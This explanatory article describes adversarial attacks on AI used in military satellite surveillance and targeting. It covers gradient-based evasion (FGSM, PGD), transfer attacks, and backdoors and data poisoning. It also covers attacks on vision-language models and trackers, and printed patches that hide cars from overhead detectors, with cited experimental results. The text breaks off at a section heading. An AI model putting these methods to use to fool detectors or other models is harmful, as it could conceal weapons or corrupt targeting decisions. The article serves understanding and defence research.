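# How adversarial attacks could degrade AI used for military space surveillance and targeting

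## What is AI used for in military space surveillance and targeting?

In military space surveillance, satellites photograph things on Earth such as airfields, ships and missile launchers, while telescopes and radars, most of them on the ground, track the satellites. Both produce far more data than people can review, so armed forces have added machine learning, software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It finds aircraft and vehicles in images, and helps sort tens of thousands of objects in orbit and flag the few that behave oddly.

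An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a system err by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the model itself. Painting a pattern on a roof may be enough, so an attacker does not always need to break into a computer. The harm depends on where the error enters the process and whether a person checks the result before anyone acts on it.

### From a satellite image to a target list

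A commercial satellite image of an airbase might cover an area of ten kilometres by ten at a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres, so each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. An F-22 fighter, about 19 metres long, would span about 60 pixels. At a ground sample distance of three metres, it would span six, and hardly anyone could identify the type of aircraft.

The picture has about 1.1 billion pixels. Computers on the ground correct it for the terrain and the angle of view and attach coordinates. They then cut it into roughly 1,100 tiles, because a typical vision model accepts an image of perhaps 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Those tiles cover only one base, and a military may want pictures of every base in a region every day.

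Each tile then goes to a detector, a machine learning model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a location (usually a rectangle), a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. During training, a computer adjusted millions of numbers inside the detector until its rectangles matched the ones people had drawn by hand on thousands of example images. The detector contains no written definition of an aircraft. Someone then chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software passes on only the detections that score higher.

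An analyst reviews the detector's alerts. If the process is careful, she compares each one with earlier pictures and other evidence, such as radio intercepts, and discards those that turn out to be a fuel truck or a shadow. She usually doesn't check the tiles that produced no alert, because the detector was bought to spare her that work. She therefore has a fair chance of catching a false alarm but a much poorer chance of catching a miss, which is much of the reason evasion is attractive to an opponent.

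If the object matters, the analyst's staff proposes it as a target. Under US doctrine, intelligence officers then recheck the evidence, lawyers and commanders check the proposal against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a commander approves it. This process produces a list of targets with coordinates and a suitable weapon for each. Under the doctrine, people therefore make every decision after the detector has run, but they consider only the objects it passed on.

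The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns overhead imagery into intelligence, has the most responsibility of any US agency for the first half of this work. In 2023 it took over the part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, that applies computer vision to imagery. Analysts normally use the automated detections as leads. In mid-2025, however, the NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency had begun to circulate some products that no human had worked on. Any check of those products by an analyst happens after they are distributed.

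### How to measure a detector

Two numbers describe how well a detector does, and they pull against each other. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real. With TP for true detections, FN for missed objects and FP for false alarms:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If 20 aircraft are on the base and the detector raises 25 alerts, of which 18 are aircraft, its recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its precision is 18 out of 25, or 72%. With a lower threshold, the detector would probably find one of the two missed aircraft but also flag more fuel trucks as aircraft.

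An airbase is an easy case, because the analyst already knows that aircraft will be there. Searching open country for mobile missile launchers is harder. Suppose that ten of 10,000 tiles contain a launcher, and that a detector finds nine of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles. The analyst then receives about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 8% because launchers are so rare.

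An opponent can lower recall by hiding launchers, or lower precision by scattering objects that set off false alarms. An analyst who has opened a hundred images with no launchers in them may stop opening them, or may raise the threshold and filter out real launchers along with the false alarms.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military feeds the detections, along with much other data, into the Maven Smart System. This is a decision support system, which is software that combines data from many sources and proposes assessments or actions to people. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, and is developed by the software company Palantir. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a profile of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, the system merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets, weigh their options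 and follow the outcome.

In the 2026 Iran war, Maven collected information on enemy positions from radar signals, drone imagery and electronic communications as well as satellite imagery, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A false detection in a satellite image may stand out when the other feeds contradict it, but each feed also gives an attacker another place to plant false data.

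Maven has spread quickly through the US military. By March 2026 it was in use in every combatant command, the regional and functional headquarters that run US operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). In a 9 March memorandum obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which brings stable funding. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). A month later the Marine Corps, which had limited Maven to certain commands and one classified network, opened it to the whole service, including the reserves, on any network the licence covers. The Pentagon now uses Maven for supply chains, force readiness and budgets as well as targeting, and Marines file their situation reports through it.

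Public descriptions differ on how much of the targeting the AI does. ExecutiveGov describes users identifying targets with Maven's help, while *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, describes the platform itself analysing battlefield data and identifying targets. A misled detector matters more if the platform identifies targets itself.

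The wartime figures do not show how much AI detection contributed to targeting. In the first 96 hours of the war, US forces bombed over 2,000 separate Iranian targets that they had identified with Maven's help, according to defense officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). That is about one every three minutes. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But that count includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Because factories do not move, planners had probably listed many of those sites long before the war and did not need a detector to find them. Detectors are more useful for finding things that move, such as launchers and aircraft, and the published totals do not show how many of those targets AI first detected in satellite images.

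With a new target every few minutes, staff can check each one only briefly unless many people share the work. The Arms Control Association reports that critics claimed overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in Iran. The critics were alleging ordinary mistakes, and nobody in that account suggests that Iran tricked the software.

Russia, China and Israel are also building similar systems, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026). The paper argues that reliance on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a military strategy in its own right.

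### MizarVision and the bases in the Middle East

Maven's users work mostly on classified networks, but MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, has done a related job in public. It uses AI to analyse satellite images and posts the labelled results on social media. It has fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. In the last days of February 2026, just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the company posted images marking seven F-22s on the tarmac and four on the runway at Ovda Air Base in Israel. Other posts marked seven E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The company also labelled missile defences.

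The source of MizarVision's images is disputed, and the company does not disclose it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) found signs of a mix of Chinese and Western imagery, some of it apparently from Airbus and the American provider Vantor. Vantor said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, also an American provider, said it had checked the wartime images and they did not come from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, understood that MizarVision buys much of its imagery from the operators of China's Jilin satellites.

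The claim that Iran used the labelled images for targeting comes from the Australian broadcaster ABC News. Zwartz and Calderwood (2026), in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, cite an unnamed source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the material and that it would have helped them rank targets for missiles and drones. A second unnamed US official, based in Australia, confirmed to ABC that the classified assessment existed. ABC also reported that MizarVision published the positions of Patriot air defence batteries at Prince Sultan Air Base on 24 February and of dozens of aircraft there on 27 February. Less than 48 hours after the second post, an Iranian attack on the base fatally wounded an American service member.

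The sequence is only suggestive. Iran knew where Prince Sultan Air Base was, but it may not have known which aircraft were on which apron that week. The DIA source argued more specifically that particular capabilities identified in the posts later became targets. Outsiders cannot test that claim without the underlying intelligence. Iran may also have had better sources. The Inquirer's story mentions an earlier report that Russia was giving Tehran targeting information, and it describes US officials and experts as divided over whether adversaries were making real use of the Chinese firms' tools. Some analysts thought the firms were overstating what they could do.

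China's foreign ministry rejected the link. It told ABC that the companies had obtained the imagery from open sources, called this "a routine market practice", and accused unnamed parties of maliciously tying the conflict to China.

Washington nonetheless imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms on 8 May 2026. JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery of US assets* reports a different accusation against each firm. The Earth Eye allegedly gave imagery directly to Iran, while Chang Guang Satellite Technology allegedly photographed US and allied sites at Iran's request. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* lists MizarVision under a legal heading that covers assistance to Iran with arms, but it describes the firm only as publishing open-source images of US military activity. That is a much lesser accusation than the one the DIA source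 made to ABC. Beijing also objected to the sanctions, saying they had no basis in international law, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*.

The wider suspicion continued into September, when Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese geospatial data had improved Iran's targeting over several months, with an attack on a US base in Jordan as an example. Bresnick and Probasco add that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

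The posts made the output of MizarVision's detector public, whatever Iran did with them. A force that relies on published labels did not train the model, does not know its recall or precision, and may have no analyst able to check its output. Its opponent can also read the labels and see which of its own aircraft the system identified correctly and which it missed.

### From a point of light to a suspected manoeuvre

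Space domain awareness means detecting, tracking and identifying objects in orbit and judging what they are doing. It relies on data with much less detail than a satellite photograph. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, appears as a single point of light to nearly every telescope on the ground.

Suppose a telescope records such a point five times in one night. Software removes the stars, leaving five directions and times that form a short track. For satellites in lower orbits, radar does the same job and also measures distance. The software then compares the track with the predicted position of every object in the catalogue. If one prediction fits, the software uses the new measurements to refine its estimate of that object's orbit. If none fits, the track may belong to a new satellite, a piece of debris, or a known satellite that has changed orbit.

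A program then calculates the orbit using physics rather than machine learning. It finds the path under gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight that best matches the measurements, and the result goes into the catalogue. The US Space Force publishes much of its catalogue as two-line element sets, a standard short text format for orbits, and satellite operators around the world rely on them.

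Learned models help with tasks around this core. They can pick faint objects out of noisy telescope images. They can also help identify an object from its light curve, a record of its brightness over time that analysts can use to infer its shape and rotation. Models can also be used for anomaly detection, which *AI cybersecurity* (Kaczmarek, 2025) describes as a way to identify potential threats and close approaches.

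Anomaly alerts are possible because even a small manoeuvre soon moves a satellite measurably away from its predicted position. If a satellite in low orbit fires its engine and changes its speed along its path by Δv, then after a time t it is roughly 3 × Δv × t from where it was predicted to be along the orbit. A change of one centimetre per second adds up to about 2.6 kilometres in a day. Since the satellite moves at some 7.5 kilometres per second, it passes overhead about a third of a second off schedule, which a good sensor can measure. It is harder to tell whether the engine or a patch of denser air caused the gap, but a learned model can help by comparing the gap with the object's history.

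The alert goes to an orbital analyst, who asks for more observations and decides whether the manoeuvre happened. An officer then has to judge its purpose. A satellite that approaches another may be inspecting it or preparing to damage it, and the orbit can look the same either way.

The Space Force runs this process for the US military. Its Space Surveillance Network of radars and telescopes supplies observations, and the Unified Data Library, a shared database, adds observations from companies and allies. By 2025 the service was moving the catalogue work from SPADOC, a computer system designed during the Cold War, to newer software called ATLAS. Such software mostly uses physics to fit orbits and keeps records, so an attack on a learned model in this chain would usually distort the label or the alert but not the calculated orbit. False observations would distort the orbit calculations as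 well.

### The basic attacks

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself, so that the model misses or mislabels something. An air force might lay a pattern across its parked aircraft so that a detector scores them below the threshold. Kaczmarek gives an example that doesn't involve images, in which radio signals imitate valid commands closely enough to get past an AI that checks commands for a spacecraft.

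In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by adding mislabelled images, so that the finished model makes errors even when no one has altered the scene it observes. A backdoor is a more selective form of data poisoning, in which the attacker plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model still does well on test images without the trigger, so its recall and precision on those images don't reveal the backdoor to the buyer.

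An attacker's knowledge of the target matters as much as the method. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at best submit inputs and observe the outputs. A foreign military can rarely do even that with a classified detector, so its natural choice is a transfer attack. It computes the attack against its own substitute model and then uses it on the unseen one, hoping that models trained on similar images share weaknesses. Kaczmarek describes how an attacker who can query the target can build a working copy of it and study the copy for weak points.

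This is relevant to MizarVision, which regularly publishes labelled images. Each image pairs an input with an answer, so an outsider with enough of them could learn something about how the detector behaves. The labels would be an imperfect guide, because an employee may have corrected them before posting.

### Attack or ordinary error?

Detectors also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Cloud can hide half a runway, and a model trained on summer images can miss vehicles when snow changes the background. If an aircraft type was not in the training data, the detector may label it as the most similar type that was. These errors are not adversarial attacks, but they may reduce recall as much as an attack would, or more.

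The distinction matters because of how developers test these systems. They hold back some labelled images, run the detector on them and report its recall. That figure reasonably predicts ordinary performance if the test images resemble those the detector will see later. It doesn't predict performance against an opponent, who will look for a case in which the detector fails and arrange for it to occur where it suits them. A detector with 95% recall in testing could still miss every launcher that carries a pattern that fools it.

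It is difficult to tell afterwards whether a failure was an attack or had an ordinary cause. Analysts can often recognise cloud, which is visible in the picture, and snow, which degrades results across a whole region. An unfamiliar aircraft is harder to distinguish from a successful evasion attack, because in both cases the detector fails on one type of object and works well on everything around it. Kaczmarek notes that the opacity of deep learning models hinders investigation after an incident, and that separating an attack from a malfunction or an environmental effect can be exceptionally hard in space. Some failures may also go unnoticed. A false alarm leads someone to open the picture and see the mistake, but if the detector misses a launcher, the screen shows an empty field and no one has a reason to look again unless another sensor reports the launcher.

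## Why can small changes to an image mislead a detector?

A detector turns the pixels of an image tile into confidence scores through many multiplications and additions. Slight changes to the pixels usually change the scores only slightly. But an attacker who can work out how each pixel affects a score can choose thousands of tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction. The score for a parked aircraft may then fall below the detection threshold, even though the image looks unaltered to an analyst. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers edited image files directly.

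### Finding the most harmful change

A model's loss is a single number that measures how wrong its answers are. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

Let x be the image, with the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, y the correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The attacker looks for the change r that does the following:

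maximise J(x + r, y, θ), subject to |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the change small. If ε is 0.01, no pixel may become brighter or darker by more than 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 steps on the usual 256-level scale. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "fuel truck", and minimises the loss for that label instead.

No computer could try every combination of changes to thousands of pixels, but the gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓJ, offers a shortcut. It lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter, and a computer can calculate the whole list in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each entry:

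r = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y, θ))

If brightening a pixel would raise the loss, the attacker brightens it by the full ε, and otherwise darkens it by ε. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as a rule of thumb that takes little compute. But for a simple enough model, it gives the exact answer.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a model classifies an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which is large enough to hold one F-22 at a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres. The model multiplies the value of each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it labels the image "aircraft".

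The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 and wants to lower the score, so he darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If he changed each pixel by the same amount but tossed a coin for the direction, most of the effects would cancel out. The typical size of such a random sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

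√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The coordinated change therefore shifts the score 100 times as much as random noise, although both would look like the same faint grain. If the original score was 0.5, a standard conversion (the logistic function) turns it into a confidence of 62%. Random noise leaves the confidence at 62%, but the coordinated change lowers the score to −0.5 and the confidence to 38%, below a 50% threshold.

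The advantage of a coordinated change over random noise grows with the size of the image. On a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the coordinated change would be 1,000 times as powerful. A developer who tests a detector on noisy images therefore learns little about how it would perform against an attacker.

The example leaves out much of what happens in a real detector, which is a deep network with many layers of calculation. The effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the gradient is accurate only close to the original image, and a single large step can fail. A detector also proposes many overlapping rectangles for the same aircraft, and the attacker has to lower all their scores below the threshold. The arithmetic also doesn't fully explain why deep networks are so easy to mislead. Czaja and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a complete theory was still lacking.

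Iterative methods deal with the first problem by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y, θ)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The best-known version is projected gradient descent. In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) tested it on a model trained to classify whether 200-metre-square tiles of Rio de Janeiro contained a building. The model classified 92% of ordinary tiles correctly. When the attacker had full access to the model, both the single-step and the iterative attack succeeded at several values of ε. A third method, DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, succeeded every time but took an average of 226 seconds.

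### The first tests on satellite images

Czaja and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of such attacks on visible-light satellite images. A single satellite picture can span more than 11 kilometres, and they considered it "implausible" that an attacker could subtly alter all of it, so they confined the attack to one opaque square in the middle of the picture. The colours within the square could change a great deal, with only a mild penalty for standing out.

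The researchers attacked a model that sorted whole pictures into 63 kinds of site. They chose 66 places, each with at least eight pictures from different dates, and kept only pictures taken with little cloud, a high sun and the satellite fairly close to overhead. The model had labelled all of these correctly. Using full knowledge of the model, the researchers calculated squares that would make it label a picture "crop field", "hospital", "office building" or "park", and pasted them into the image files.

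| Width of square | Chosen label, square computed from one picture | Chosen label, square computed from four pictures | Any wrong label, square computed from four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% | 67.3% |

A square computed from four pictures did much better than one computed from a single picture, because it had to work under several sets of conditions. But the researchers measured success over the whole sequence of pictures for each place, apparently including those used to compute the square. Some sequences had only eight pictures, so part of the improvement may come from the attacker having already seen half of them.

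The rates for the attacker's chosen label are the better evidence, because a plain grey square would rarely produce that exact label. A plain square might have caused many of the other errors by itself, since a square 50 metres wide can cover most of a building, but the study gives no comparison with one.

The attack was also fragile. One square made the model label a helipad as an office building, but the model correctly labeled a nearly identical picture of the same helipad with the same square. The pictures did not line up exactly, so the square had landed in a slightly different place.

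### Attacking a model nobody can see

These attacks all require the target model's gradient, so an opponent facing a classified detector can only use a transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute model.

The simple model above helps explain why that can work. Suppose a second model also has weights of +0.01 and −0.01, and its signs match those of the first for 60% of the pixels. A change computed on the first model then pushes the second model's score in the intended direction at 6,000 pixels and in the opposite direction at 4,000. The net effect is 2,000 × 0.0001, or 0.2, which is a fifth of the original effect but still 20 times that of random noise. If the signs matched for only half of the pixels, the transferred change would have no more effect than random noise.

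Two models may resemble each other because they learned from similar images, or because they started from the same public model. Labelled satellite images are scarce, so developers often take a public model already trained on more than a million ordinary photographs and retrain only its last layers.

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*. Using 5,000 ordinary photographs and no satellite images, they computed patterns that drove 12 of a public model's internal units far above their normal values. The satellite models built on that public model still contained those units, so the same patterns disrupted them too. An attacker could prepare such a pattern in advance and add it to any picture, whereas DeepFool computes a separate change for each one. The patterns altered pixels by up to about 6% of the brightness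 range, six times as much as in the example above, and a change of that size may be visible on a smooth surface such as a runway.

On a set of aerial images with 21 categories, a classifier built on the public model ResNet-18 dropped from 93% accuracy to 11% when the attacker had also used ResNet-18. The effect varied much more when the attacker had used a different model. A classifier built on VGG-19 fell from 91% to 35% under an attack computed on VGG-11, a smaller model of the same family, but only to 66% under an attack computed on ResNet-18. Attacks can also transfer well between families, since the same ResNet-18 attack reduced a VGG-11 classifier's accuracy from 91% to 38%. The weakest result came from a simpler attack computed on VGG-11, which reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on MobileNet from 94% to 86%.

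The researchers could test every combination to see which worked, but an attacker facing a classified detector could not. He would probably learn whether he had chosen well only after relying on the attack. More computing power doesn't necessarily help him, because an attack that fits one substitute very closely may exploit quirks that no other model shares.

Smoother patterns may transfer better to other models. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that adds computed fog to an image. The fog's broad, soft shapes affect features that many models use, and the attack had a success rate of 83.74% on models it had not been computed against. It also remained effective after JPEG compression and filtering, which tend to remove fine-grained patterns. However, the fog exists only in the image file, and nobody can arrange real fog so precisely.

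### Models that describe images in words

Some newer systems are vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture in words. An analyst could ask one about a type of vehicle that nobody had trained a detector to find. Many of these systems are built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. *REOBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for foundation models that work with satellite images, noted that earlier robustness research in the field had covered only models built for a single task.

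Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GeoThreat*, attacked several vision-language models without access to their internals. They used five versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions, as substitutes. CLIP converts a picture into lists of numbers that represent its content. Over 300 small steps, the attack altered one picture until its numbers resembled those of a second picture. The goal was to make the target model describe the second picture when given the altered one.

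In tests on 500 pairs of land-use images, this worked 72% to 75% of the time on GeoChat, a model built for satellite images. It worked on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 50% of the time when the altered images came from one collection and 71% when they came from the other. GeoChat may have been easier to fool because it contains a version of CLIP, so the attacker's substitute models resembled part of it.

The choice of method made a large difference. AttackVLM, an older method, succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 2% to 12% of cases in the first of those two tests, depending on which version of CLIP served as the substitute. Attackers often combine several substitutes to avoid relying on the quirks of one. Combining all five gave AttackVLM a 9% success rate against GPT-5-mini, lower than with the best single substitute, though it did help against the other models.

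The tests also used a fairly loose standard for success. A language model compared the description of the altered picture with the description of the chosen one, and any similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a success. Meeting that standard is easier than making a model report a particular falsehood about an airbase. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, so the results may not hold for the newest systems.

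Other researchers have extended this work to vision-language models for infrared images (*AirflowAttack*, 2026) and to models that look up reference material before they answer (*From Clouds to Hallucinations*, 2026).

### Losing a moving object

Some satellites record video, which software can use to follow a ship or vehicle from frame to frame. A common type of tracker stores a small picture of the object from the first frame. In each later frame, it searches the area around the object's last position for the rectangle that best matches the stored picture. An attacker can therefore mislead the tracker by making some other rectangle a better match, without causing the software to misidentify the object.

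In *Adversarial Examples in Visual Object Tracking in Satellite Videos*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked five trackers of this type with a version of projected gradient descent. They altered the search area in each frame and carried part of the change over to the next, since consecutive frames look much alike. They tested the attack on two collections of satellite video, SatSOT and VISO, and measured the results with two scores from 0 to 1. The success score measures how well the predicted rectangle overlaps the true one. Precision, which has a different meaning for detectors, measures how often the predicted centre is close to the true centre.

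| Score across the five trackers | Before the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success, SatSOT | 0.338–0.422 | 0.016–0.030 |
| Success, VISO | 0.314–0.368 | 0.013–0.019 |
| Precision, SatSOT | 0.583–0.690 | 0.063–0.092 |
| Precision, VISO | 0.669–0.773 | 0.063–0.091 |

Under attack, the trackers almost completely lost their objects. They were not very accurate even before the attack, because a vehicle in satellite video may be only a few pixels wide. Even *HTTrack*, which presents a newer tracker, reports success rates of only 52.9% on SatSOT and 32.6% on VISO without an attack. But low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack worked on video from drones and ordinary cameras. On one set of ordinary video, a tracker's success score fell from 0.643 to 0.072.

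However, all five trackers were closely related. In the published peer review of Zhang and colleagues' paper, a referee asked about trackers that propose their rectangles in a different way. Success against one family of trackers is weak evidence of success against others. Attacks made for still images do not transfer easily to tracking either. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) cites earlier work in which two classic image attacks worked poorly against trackers.

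Newer trackers that follow many objects at once have their own weaknesses. Some keep a fixed number of slots for objects, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes an attack that fills those slots with objects that don't exist. A second attack erases the tracker's stored information about real objects. Together they lowered a combined accuracy score by up to about 30 points and made trackers confuse one object with another more than ten times as often. The tests used street-level video of pedestrians, whereas ships in satellite video are usually smaller and further apart.

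Attackers can also target software that compares two pictures of the same place from different dates and labels what has changed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested six such models on four datasets. Depending on the dataset and the type of change, the attacks hid real changes, produced false ones or made the model mislabel what had changed. Some attacks altered only one of the two pictures. An opponent who gained access to an archive might therefore be able to disrupt the comparison by editing only the older picture.

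### Getting access to the pixels

The main limit on all these attacks is that the attacker must change the image file after the satellite takes the picture and before the detector processes it. That means breaking into the satellite's data link, a ground station, an imagery supplier or the military's own network. If the attacker alters the picture before the ground computers correct it for terrain and cut it into tiles, those steps may blur or shift a finely calculated pattern.

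Someone with that much access could also erase a launcher from the picture or substitute last week's image, but a computed change is harder to notice. An analyst who finds the launcher missing from one picture but visible in another from the same hour has evidence of tampering. If the launcher is visible in both and the detector missed it in one, the failure looks like an ordinary mistake.

An attacker who can't edit the image file can't realistically make changes this small. *Bilateral Adversarial Patch Generating Network for the Object Tracking Algorithm* (2023) notes that pixel-level noise is difficult to apply in the physical world. To alter a picture of an airbase by 1% per pixel, a ground crew would have to repaint the site in 30-centimetre squares, and haze and sunlight would change the shades more from one day to the next than the paint did. The practical alternative is to put a bold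 pattern on a small area, such as a roof or an aircraft's wings, before the satellite passes.

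## Can patterns on the ground hide objects from overhead detectors?

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to mislead a vision model, then printed or painted and placed in a scene. Researchers have used printed patches to make a detector miss real cars filmed from a balcony and a drone. Another team tested a different kind of patch in a desert and found no effect. Neither team used satellite images, which usually contain much less detail than drone video.

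### What a pattern must survive

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce, so a vivid pattern comes out duller when printed. Outdoors, shade and glare change the colours again, haze reduces the contrast, and dust or snow may cover part of the pattern. If the camera points 30 degrees away from the vertical, a flat square appears 13% shorter in one direction. The camera's optics blur neighbouring points together, and computers on the ground may resize the image before it reaches the detector.

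Distance removes the fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much of it is lost. If a pattern is R dots across and s metres wide, and the ground sample distance is g metres, then the number of dots across one image pixel is:

ρ = R × g / s

Their decal was 256 dots across and 2 metres wide, and each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so about seven dots fell across each pixel. The sensor averages those dots into a single colour. If each pixel covered 30 centimetres, about 38 dots would fall across it. A pattern meant for a satellite therefore has to be made of blotches of colour at least a pixel or two wide.

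### Designing for many conditions at once

The designer doesn't know the light or the camera angle in advance. The usual solution, called expectation over transformation, is to compute a pattern that works well on average across many simulated conditions. A computer pastes the pattern into a training picture at a random size, angle and brightness, and runs the detector on the result. It then uses the gradient to adjust the pattern's colours slightly, as in a pixel-level attack, and repeats this thousands of times with other pictures and conditions.

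Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 at midday but leaves it at 0.9 in the morning, in the evening and in haze, for an average of 0.7. Another pattern lowers the confidence to 0.4 in all four conditions. A designer who simulated only midday would choose the first pattern, which would fail in the other three. Averaging over all four conditions favours the second pattern, which keeps the confidence below a detection threshold of 0.5 every time.

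Designers usually add two penalties to the calculation that produces the pattern, one for colours a printer can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring dots, which a camera would blur.

The method prepares a pattern only for the conditions its designer simulated, and the simulation may be inaccurate. A pattern that has to work in many conditions also can't exploit the details of any one of them.

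### Printed patches on real cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first tests of printed patches filmed from above. They retrained YOLOv3, a popular detector from 2018, on overhead pictures of cars and attacked it with full knowledge of its internals.

The researchers tried a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof of a car, and a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around it. With the strips, a driver could park inside the pattern and leave the car unaltered. During design, the researchers varied the patterns' size, angle, brightness and contrast, and added random noise. They computed separate patterns for a side street, filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres, and a car park, filmed from a drone at 60 metres.

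They first pasted the patterns into image files. The roof patch lowered the detector's score for a car by an average of 71% in the street and 88% in the car park. The strips, which they tried only in the street, lowered it by 81%. But random patterns on the roof also lowered the score, by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Much of the effect may therefore have come simply from covering part of the car.

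The researchers then printed the computed patterns on coated paper and filmed three cars with and without them. The table gives the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Place and conditions | Car | Roof patch | Strips on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, parked in sun | Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Side street, parked in sun | White | 0.285 | 0.748 |
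| Side street, parked in shade | Grey | 0.255 | not tested |
| Side street, parked in shade | White | 0.197 | not tested |
| Side street, moving | Grey | 0.343 | not tested |
| Side street, moving | White | 0.286 | not tested |
| Car park, parked in sun | Grey | 0.509 | not tested |
| Car park, parked in sun | White | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, parked in shade | Blue | 0.208 | not tested |

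If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.251 lowers its score to 0.23, well below a detection threshold of 0.5. A ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.67, so the detector still reports the car. The attack would therefore usually have hidden the white car in the street but not in the car park.

The digital tests were a poor guide to these results. In the digital tests, the strips worked better than the roof patch, and the attack worked better in the car park than in the street. Both findings were reversed when the grey and white cars were filmed. An attacker who relied on digital tests alone might therefore choose the less effective pattern. The researchers did not film any cars with random printed patterns, so it is unclear how well a plain sheet of paper would have worked.

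Simulating weather during design didn't help either. On pictures of the street with simulated weather, a roof patch designed with simulated rain, snow and fog lowered the score by 56%, while one designed without them lowered it by 62%. The patterns designed for weather were dimmer, which may have weakened them.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes a very similar experiment with YOLOv3 and reaches similar conclusions about strips, roof patches and weather. But its patches have the same dimensions as those of Du and colleagues, and its physical scores for the roof patch cover exactly the range in the table for the side street, 0.197 to 0.343. It would therefore be unwise to count it as an independent field test.

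These averages also mean different things for video and for single pictures. If a detector misses a car in most frames of a drone video, the few frames in which it finds the car may still be enough to alert an analyst. A satellite may take only one picture of a site that day, so a patch that works most of the time has a better chance of hiding a car in that picture, if the satellite's camera can resolve the pattern.

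### The desert test

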